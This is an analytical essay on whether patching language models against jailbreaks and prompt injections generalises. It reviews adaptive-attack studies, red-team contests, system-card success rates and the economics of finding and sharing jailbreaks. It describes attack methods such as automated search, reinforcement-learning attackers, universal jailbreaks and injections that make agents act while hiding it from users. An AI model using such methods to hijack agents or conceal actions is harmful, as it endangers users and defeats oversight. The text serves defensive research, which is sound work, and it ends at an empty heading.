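Adversarial training is the best evidence that repairs generalise, since it protects against attacks that nobody used in training. It repeats attack and repair many times before release. But it took seven years to raise accuracy under attack from 46% to 75% on tiny images, and that was with fixed rules for attackers, which attackers who use text can change.

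### What a certified defence guarantees

A *certified defence* comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

One well-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and the most common label wins. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets that label, the answer cannot change unless the attacker moves the picture by more than

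*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the amount of noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and *R* is the ordinary straight-line distance between pictures, treated as lists of colour values. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, suppose that *σ* is 0.25 and 99% of the copies are labelled "cat". Then *R* is about 0.58. An attacker who spread that distance evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture could change each colour value by about 2.7 out of 255, well below the usual limit of 8.

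The guarantee covers only changes up to that distance. A slightly rotated picture may look the same to a person but be much further than that from the original. The proof also shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. More noise extends the guarantee but makes pictures harder to recognise, and estimating *p* reliably can take thousands of copies of each picture.

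Within its limits, a certified defence works without anyone having seen the attack, much as a parameterised query does. To get the same protection for a chatbot, a developer would first have to define which changes to a text count as small. The number of words changed is not a reliable measure, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

### Whether real attackers would do this

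The researchers who broke these defences usually had a complete copy of the system and could attack it as often as they liked. They didn't risk losing an account after repeated failures, and they didn't need to make money from the attack.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues raised this objection in a 2022 paper whose title includes "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*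 (2026) raises the same objection for software that detects network intruders, because outsiders cannot see its gradients and have simpler ways to evade it.

Athalye and colleagues argued that a defence has to withstand any attacker within the conditions its designers set, including one who invents a new method. They also argued that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power makes no sense, because a system that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

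Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack that uses only the classifier's final answer can do as well as one that uses gradients, if it runs for long enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the best. Such attacks need many attempts, so a developer who runs the system can block people who make too many. In practice, that limit could improve security more than a few points of robust accuracy would, but the three studies of broken defences did not test one.

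The objection is valid when estimating how much harm to expect, since that depends on whether anyone gains from an attack. But a designer who claimed 57% robust accuracy for a defence that had less than 5% was still wrong.

The studies also leave out most of the deploy-and-patch loop. Designers published a defence and other researchers broke it, but nobody was running it as a product, watching for attacks and repairing it within days. The results are therefore no evidence of whether defenders would notice attacks, how fast they could respond or how much loss they could tolerate. They are much better evidence about generalisation, because the designers were trying to stop attacks they had not seen. They had usually tested for this, but nearly always overestimated how well their defences would work.

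### From pictures to text

In 2025, a group that again included Carlini examined twelve defences for language models. Earlier that year, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Position* that research on attacks and defences would be even harder for language models than it had been for images.

One reason is that success is harder to define. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" is plainly a mistake, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one. A developer whose output filter resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

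Rando and colleagues also point out that attackers may write whatever they like, so text has no equivalent of the image limit of 8 out of 255. Finding attacks is also harder, because text changes in whole tokens and gradients are a poor guide to which token to try. When they wrote, people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did, so a defence can pass an automated test just because the test is weak. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

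These difficulties are greater for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection often has a clear goal, such as getting an agent to send an email, and that a researcher can check whether the agent sent it. They also accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but see very little improvement against the most determined attackers.

They conclude that if researchers cannot make progress even on narrow, precisely defined problems, there is little hope for the broader, vaguer problems of language-model security. That is too pessimistic about agents, though perhaps not about chatbots. An image classifier has to classify every picture correctly, but the developer of an agent can make it ask the user before sending an email, or give it no way to send one.

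## Experiments on language models: whether a fix stops attacks it has not seen

A developer who fixes a language model after an attack can expect the next attack to be slightly different, so a fix is much more useful if it also stops attacks nobody has seen yet. Experiments on this seem to contradict each other. A defence that has been shown a few attacks can do very well at stopping similar ones, but attackers who are allowed to keep working on a finished defence usually get through.

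### One example of each jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested most directly whether fixes generalise to new attacks. They accepted that no defence stops every jailbreak and asked how much a developer could achieve by reacting quickly to the ones that appear.

The researchers put a filter in front of each of three language models. The filter was another language model, which read every request first and blocked suspected jailbreaks. They then simulated a developer who had seen one successful jailbreak for each of six strategies. They had a model write 1,000 imitations for each strategy, covering many harmful requests, and retrained the filter on these together with harmless requests.

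The success rate of new jailbreaks that used the same strategies fell by 99.6%, or more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of the strategies, such as one that hid a request in a different code from the original. The success rate of the altered versions fell by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. Retraining on the six original examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both tests, and adding the imitations brought it down to about 1.3%. This is encouraging for deploy-and-patch, since a developer can use computing power to generate imitations instead of waiting for hundreds of people to attack. Peng and colleagues also tried a filter made of fixed text patterns, which worked well against the same strategies but lost much more of its effect against altered ones than retraining did.

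After retraining, the filter refused harmless requests only slightly more often. That may be partly because the retraining used harmless requests from the same collection as the test.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers chose the altered strategies themselves. Nobody studied the retrained filter to find a way past it, and Peng and colleagues say attackers who know about the method may be able to design strategies that exploit it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the premise of visibility. They warn that reacting quickly may not be enough if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

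### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, let attackers look for ways past twelve published defences. Some added warnings or markers to the prompt, and others trained the model on known attacks. Four were filters, and two relied on a test meant to be hidden from attackers.

The researchers used four kinds of attack and chose the most promising for each defence. The first followed gradients, as in the attacks on image classifiers. The second used a language model that learned by trial and error. The third was an automated search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

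Original tests of most of the defences found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Against MELON, which uses a hidden test, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without details of how the defence worked and in 95% with them.

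The full results vary more than these figures. The table shows some of them for AgentDojo, a set of simulated everyday tasks for agents. Each success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, and the search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Model | Defence | Success with a fixed attack | Success with the search | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
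| Llama-3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting (markers in the prompt) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON (a hidden test) | 0% | 71% | 110 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that MetaSecAlign provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That is fair if the only question is whether attackers eventually succeed, but the median number of attempts rose from 14 to 37. At one cent per attempt, the attacker pays 23 cents more, which would deter nobody. At $2.51 per attempt, as in the earlier example where the platform closes accounts it catches, the cost rises from about $35 to $93. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect.

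GPT-5 Mini also resisted attack in about half of the scenarios when Spotlighting or PIGuard protected it. Nasr and colleagues believe that running the search several times in parallel would succeed in most of these scenarios too, which is plausible because the search's results varied a lot from run to run.

They say they did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and argued that a defence is not secure in the way that good encryption is if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. This is a reasonable way to test a designer's claim, but it does not show whether an attack is profitable. Suppose that a day on the cluster costs $5,000 and each success brings in $50. To make a profit, the attacker needs one text that works on more than 100 targets.

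People did better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. But the best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the contestants did not know which defences they faced, or whether they faced any.

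Some of the filters also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. An agent running on Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks with no attack and no defence, but only 39% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues did not test agents that settle on a plan before reading any outside text, because most of the study's attacks could not have succeeded against that design.

### Trying again

An adaptive attacker can make more attempts than a static test allows and can learn from each failure. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried to separate these two advantages in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*.

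The tests used 300 harmful requests and two small models that anyone can download. The strongest defence marked off the user's text, reminded the model of its safety obligations, and then had the model review its own answer without seeing the request. Against this defence, a fixed list of prompts succeeded on 9.7% of the requests on Qwen, one of the two models, while an attacking model with up to ten attempts per request succeeded on 45.0%. Without any defence, the figures were 34.0% and 74.3%. The attacking model and its target ran together on one consumer graphics card, so this attack did not need the large computing budget that Nasr and colleagues assumed.

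The researchers repeated the test on 100 requests but hid the model's replies from the attacker, which learned only that an attempt had failed. The attacker still succeeded on 41 of the requests against the strongest defence, so most of its advantage came from being able to try again. This suggests that developers may gain more from limiting the number of attempts than from hiding how the defence responds.

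If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded on about 64% of requests. The actual figure was 45%, which suggests the defence reliably stops some requests and is much weaker on others.

An earlier version of this defence protected only requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then applied the defence to every request, but the protected Qwen model refused 19.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 9.6% before.

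Several defences in sequence can make an attack difficult for many people. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last task, one of those with multi-step defences. Some players may have run out of time or interest. Still, more than 70 people solved the last task, and one of them sharing a working attack may be enough for others to succeed.

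### Training on more attacks, or on more kinds of attack

Developers can also train the model itself on the attacks they collect. According to Nasr and colleagues, training on an unchanging set of attacks fails, as it did with image classifiers, so developers have to keep generating new attacks against the current model during training.

OpenAI now does this on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that produces both prompt injections and jailbreaks for training. The attacker trains alongside a varied group of defending models. It earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting. OpenAI reports that a model trained with GPT-Red's help failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. This is substantial progress, although a result on the company's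 own benchmark does not show how the model would do against outsiders who try something different.

An automated attacker can find thousands of attacks without finding many different kinds. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which university researchers ran two published attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool, PISmith, broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

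The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most successful attack on the copy trained on the larger collection hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the most successful attack on the other copy. The researchers had chosen these difficult tasks because simple attacks worked on them before the training. A gap of eight tasks is weak evidence by itself, because two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. But the larger collection also produced the less robust model in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

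They think repetition is at least part of the reason. An attack tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it on other tasks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer learned to pass its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model may therefore be trained on thousands of versions of a few techniques and learn little about the rest.

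The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward when it succeeds with a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for. After this training, standard attacks succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%). The training did not make the agent less useful, and one model completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks afterwards, compared with 61.86% before.

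PIPETTE changed both the collection of attacks and the way the agent learned from them, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding variety. Learning to check an action against the user's request might help the agent resist attacks regardless of the technique used. *AutoPI* (2026) also treats variety as essential. It argues that attack tools should not aim only for a high success rate, because developers reuse the successful attacks to train and test the next system.

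Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, show that a small change to an attack can defeat a fix. They trained models to classify text, such as spam or not spam, while an automated attacker added a few words to the end of each text. Several rounds of adversarial training cut the attacker's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. The training also protected the models against a weaker method of choosing the added words.

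The researchers then moved the added words. When the words came 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the words came at the beginning, the protection did not carry over reliably at any model size. The models had learned something more general than a list of known attacks, but their protection still depended on roughly where the attack appeared.

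### Attacks that work on many systems

Generalisation also helps attackers, who can reuse an attack on systems it was not written for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest body of evidence on this, from a public contest in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 language models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or handling medical records. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts led an agent to break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

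Attacks placed in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they had first broken, especially attacks that had beaten the more robust models. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. A single template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 33% to 58% of the forbidden behaviours on five models.

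Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of them, and within 10 to 100 attempts most models failed on nearly all of them. An attacker in this test starts with a collection of proven attacks, so the results show little about how long it would take to find the first one.

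Shared weaknesses may also help defenders. If a single template works on five models, a fix that recognises what versions of the template have in common could protect all five, much as Peng and colleagues' filter learned a strategy from one example. But the companies would have to share what they learn and fix their systems before attackers had used the template widely.

Attackers can also use weaker models for practice. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that training an attacking model directly against a robust frontier model fails, because the attacker never succeeds and has nothing to learn from. This is a benefit of making models more robust, but the attacker did much better when it trained in stages of increasing difficulty.

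In a later contest, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that showed no sign of it. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that each model failed against at least one. Users cannot report an attack they do not notice, so a developer cannot rely on complaints to find examples for a fix that might generalise to new attacks.

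### Why the studies reach different conclusions

These experiments gave attackers very different opportunities, and their success rates do not all count the same thing.

| Study | What the defence had learned from | What attackers could do | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One jailbreak per strategy, plus imitations | Use new examples and altered versions that the researchers had chosen | Share of test jailbreaks that worked |
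| Nasr and colleagues (search) | Known attacks in some cases, nothing in others | Make up to 800 attempts, with feedback | Share of scenarios with at least one success |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Nothing, because the defences involved no training | Make up to ten attempts, usually with feedback | Share of requests with at least one success |
| PIPETTE | A collection of attacks that rewarded new techniques | Rewrite an attack about 250 times | Share of difficult tasks with at least one success |
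| Zou and colleagues (contest) | Whatever each company had used | Keep trying for up to a month | Share of sessions that succeeded |

Repeated attempts explain much of the apparent conflict between Peng and Nasr. The altered jailbreak's success rate fell from 50% to about 3.2%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who kept sending new versions would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 22 attempts and a 96% chance after 100. Bayoumi and colleagues' results suggest that attempts are not fully independent, so the true chances are probably lower. Even so, a fix that stops nearly all attempts of a certain kind can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

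The studies also differed in how they judged whether an attack succeeded. In AgentDojo, software can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The jailbreak studies relied on language models as judges. Nasr and colleagues found that these judges can be fooled too, and checked their successful attacks by hand.

Neither of the two main studies let both sides keep adapting. In Peng and colleagues' study, the developer responded to attacks, but the attackers did not adapt to the new filter. Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to each defence, but nobody repaired it after the first success. A developer patching a deployed system might notice an attacker's first 30 failures and close the account, or retrain the filter the same day an attack first succeeds. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a fix will survive a determined attacker, but they do not show how many rounds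 of repair it would take to make attacking unprofitable.

### Computing power and dollars

Howe and colleagues came closer to measuring that contest by comparing how much computing each side needed. They calculated how much an attacker had to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spent more on adversarial training. At every model size, the attacker's costs rose more slowly than the defender's. In simplified form,

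*A* ∝ *D*ˢ, with *s* < 1

where *A* is the attacker's computing, *D* is the defender's, and *s* describes how quickly one has to rise with the other. If *s* were one half, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. This is evidence against the premise of progress.

But the attacker's advantage was smaller with larger models, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. The largest models they trained in this way had fewer than 12 billion parameters, so their view relies on a long extrapolation.

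The comparison also leaves out an advantage for defenders, who do the adversarial training once, while the attacker in this experiment had to find new words for every text. In one example, an attack that used a millionth as much computing as the model's original training succeeded on half of the texts. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computing as one such attack reduced the success rate to less than 10%. An attacker with more than ten texts to alter would therefore use more computing than the defender used on adversarial training. This advantage disappears if one attack works on many targets, as the best ones did in Zou and colleagues' contest.

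*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measures jailbreaks by the computing they require, because a success rate alone doesn't show how much effort the attacks took. Computing is only part of an attacker's cost, since an attacker may also need skilled people. The closest figure to what an attacker would pay is still the $34.90 per successful automated attack in *SecPO*.

Prize money gives a rough idea of what human attackers cost. Zou and colleagues' contest offered $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success. Nasr and colleagues' contest offered $20,000 for 40 challenges, or $500 each, and contestants beat all 40. These sums exclude the computing cost of running the agents and much of the value of people's time. The larger contest paid less than $90 per participant on average, so many people probably took part for practice, reputation or fun.

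Developers can also buy attacks at these prices. At $2.77 each, 10,000 successful attacks would cost less than $30,000, which is very little for a large AI company. But the PIPETTE experiment suggests that a developer who pays for quantity may mostly get reworded versions of the same few techniques, and would do better to pay extra for the first example of each new technique.

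## Repeated patching of AI products and the price of an attack

With commercial products, attackers and defenders respond to each other for months, which they could not do in the experiments on language models. The products' record is therefore a test of the premise of progress, that each new version costs more to attack even as attackers improve, and the premise of speed, that fixes arrive before an attack has spread far.

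### How OpenAI patches Atlas

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against Atlas, its browser agent. The attacking model learns from its own successes and failures. Before finalizing an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, often several times.

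Engineers train a new version of the agent against this attacker, focusing on the attacks that succeed against the current version. They also use the records to improve monitors and the agent's standing instructions. In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. The company can use the same process for techniques that outsiders use.

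The agent's reasoning can show why an attack failed and how close it came to succeeding. Outsiders don't see this reasoning, and OpenAI says that gives its own attacker an advantage over them. A defender needs such an advantage in Anderson's model.

OpenAI's attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its tests with human attackers or in outside reports. It matters more to users whether the attacker finds the strategies outsiders are about to use, and OpenAI did not say how often it does. OpenAI also did not publish success rates from before and after the update, or the time between finding an attack and releasing the fix. The company does not expect ever to solve prompt injection fully, so it also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to check what the agent is about to send or buy.

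### Success rates from one model to the next

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most useful for tracking prompt injection over time. In a June 2026 comparison of large companies' disclosures, the news site VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks, and Google had published nothing on prompt injection for its Gemini 3 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.6 show few failures when an attack comes directly through the chat and more when it comes through tools or outside content.

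Anthropic's figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack contests. TechFeed reports that a new test replaced an older one because Claude models had nearly reached the older test's maximum score. The new test grew out of the contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which attackers also had to hide what the agent had done. Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes and received 8,648 successful attacks, or $4.63 per success. The earlier, larger contest paid $2.77 per success, but its attackers did not have to hide anything, so the difference doesn't show that agents had become harder to attack.

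The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the first version of the new test are from TechFeed. The rest are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
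|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| New test, 1,130 attacks | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
| New test, 1,130 attacks | Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Enlarged test, 1,804 attacks | Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Enlarged test, 1,804 attacks | Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Enlarged test, 1,804 attacks | Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

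Only figures from the same test are comparable. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts is more than twice as high on the enlarged test as on the smaller one. Comparing Opus 4.8 on the smaller test with Opus 5 on the enlarged one would therefore show almost no progress (5.5% to 4.8%), although the rate fell by nearly two-thirds on the same test.

Within each test, the newer Claude models did better, although Fable 5 and Opus 5 came out only a month apart and belong to different product lines. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 took 12 weeks. The figure for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 trials, but a sixfold difference is too large to attribute to chance.

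Other companies' models did much worse on the enlarged test. Attacks on the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and the rate for most of these models was between 24% and 53%. The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the older test.

Opus 4.5 reliably resisted some attacks, since otherwise the attack success rate after 100 attempts would have been close to 100%. But an attacker who kept trying still usually succeeded.

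### The same models against a better attacker

Gray Swan's test uses a fixed list of attacks, so Anthropic also reports results with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to attack. Gray Swan trains Shade on a set of coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario.

In September 2026, Anthropic published results for two versions of Shade. The second had trained longer and on more varied attacks. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios, out of 40, with at least one success. The last column gives results for tests that also used probes, which inspect outside material for injections before the model acts on it.

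| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |

Opus 5 resisted about 97% of attempts before the attacker was upgraded and 9% afterward, with nothing else changed. This is the best evidence in these system cards against the premise of progress, because the upgrade reduced resistance by more than any improvement between models had increased it. But Anthropic does not say what the upgrade cost, so the result can't show whether costs are rising faster for attackers or defenders.

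The probes made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but did little to stop an attacker who could keep trying. At one cent per attempt, an attacker would spend about 2 cents per success against Fable 5.1 without probes and 8 cents with them. At $2.51 per attempt, the earlier figure for a platform that closes attackers' accounts, the cost per success would rise from about $4.40 to $19.60.

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test, because real attackers usually don't know exactly which task an agent will be doing and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is reasonable, but an attacker can open an account with the same product and practise on it until the developer notices.

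Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for hacking requests and, on most of Anthropic's products, passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Coding work often triggers the classifier, and in the test with the stronger Shade it passed on about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks worked on Opus 4.8, and none worked in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. These attacks may have been easier to resist, though, since a blatant attack is probably more likely to trigger the classifier.

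So a safeguard against users who want to hack had made the product easier for other people to hijack. McGraw's complaint that patches can introduce new flaws applies here, even though the classifier worked as Anthropic had designed it to. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Results were better outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, compared with 2.5% of attempts on Fable 5. VentureBeat reported that in an older test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic then tested Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, and 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none with them.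 Testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the last result is less impressive than it would be if they had developed them against Fable 5.1.

A single model can look secure or insecure depending on the test. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. An assistant running the same model withstood 6,000 attempts, but Willison (2026) still advised against using such systems where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

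### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the effort of an attack more directly by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found one in every system they examined, but that the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

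*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as about ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one. Such a large improvement in half a year is good evidence that developers can make attacks take longer. The improvement does not extend to everything a model might refuse. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so the gains seem to be greatest where developers have worked hardest.

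AISI's figures date from December 2025. More recent tests by Anthropic's contractors suggest that some jailbreaks have become harder still, though these tests don't measure the same thing as AISI's. In about 74 hours, Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests, trying to get help exploiting known software flaws. Its testers found no universal jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 alone produced no working exploit. In four sessions, however, they obtained an exploit by combining answers that Anthropic's rules permit with the work of a less capable model. Glukhov and colleagues had described much the same problem in theory. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce such exploits about as well unaided.

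### What seven hours buys

If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find costs about $33, and one that takes seven hours costs $1,400. For someone who uses a jailbreak only once, the price per attack has risen 42-fold.

But a jailbreak is a text that people can copy. If *F* is the cost of finding it, *u* is the number of uses per day and *T* is the number of days until the developer patches it, then

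cost per use = *F* / (*u* × *T*)

With 500 uses a day, the costs are as follows:

| Time until the patch | Number of uses | Cost per use, found in ten minutes | Cost per use, found in seven hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 21 | $1.60 | $67 |
| One day | 500 | 7 cents | $2.80 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 0.2 cents | 9 cents |

A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and works for a month requires about as much effort per use as one that takes ten minutes to find and works for a day. A developer who makes jailbreaks 42 times harder to find, but takes 30 times as long to patch them, has therefore gained very little against people who share jailbreaks. A developer who can't make jailbreaks harder to find may still raise the effort per use by patching faster.

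If every patch takes a week and the next jailbreak again takes seven hours to find, one person working one day a week can keep everybody supplied with a working jailbreak. If the patch arrives the same day, finding new jailbreaks becomes a full-time job. Wide sharing also makes a jailbreak easier for the developer to notice, so sellers have a reason to limit their customers, which raises the price per use.

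The cost per use is irrelevant if a single use could be catastrophic. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one working jailbreak, and $1,400 is not much of an obstacle. The skill required may be a bigger obstacle, because AISI's testers are experts and a novice might not find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, or even in 70.

Prompt injections spread differently, because the attacker does not need other people to use the text. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it, so a text that cost $1,400 to find would cost $1.40 per inbox.

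### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has probably published the most detailed record of what it takes to make jailbreaks harder. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check users' messages and the model's answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden material.

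Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. A revised version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

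In February 2025 Anthropic opened the revised system to the public for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in bounties. The revised filter was cheap enough to use but weaker than the earlier one, which was too expensive.

The next version uses less computing and, on the evidence so far, is stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it, where the earlier system looked at answers in isolation. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system uses one-fortieth of the computing of the researchers' baseline for a filter of this kind,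 and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got full answers to all eight forbidden questions.

That result is encouraging but not conclusive. In the public challenge, four people succeeded in 3,700 hours of attempts. At that rate, testers would expect about two successes in 1,700 hours, and there would be a 16% chance of seeing none even if the new filter were no better than the old one. Anthropic says in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

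The bounties in the public challenge came to about $15 per hour of attack, much less than a security expert would charge. But a bounty attracts only people who would rather report a jailbreak than use or sell it. If someone can sell 5,000 uses of a jailbreak at $10 each, they would earn $50,000 from selling it and only $20,000 from a bounty of that size.

### Who pays for the defence

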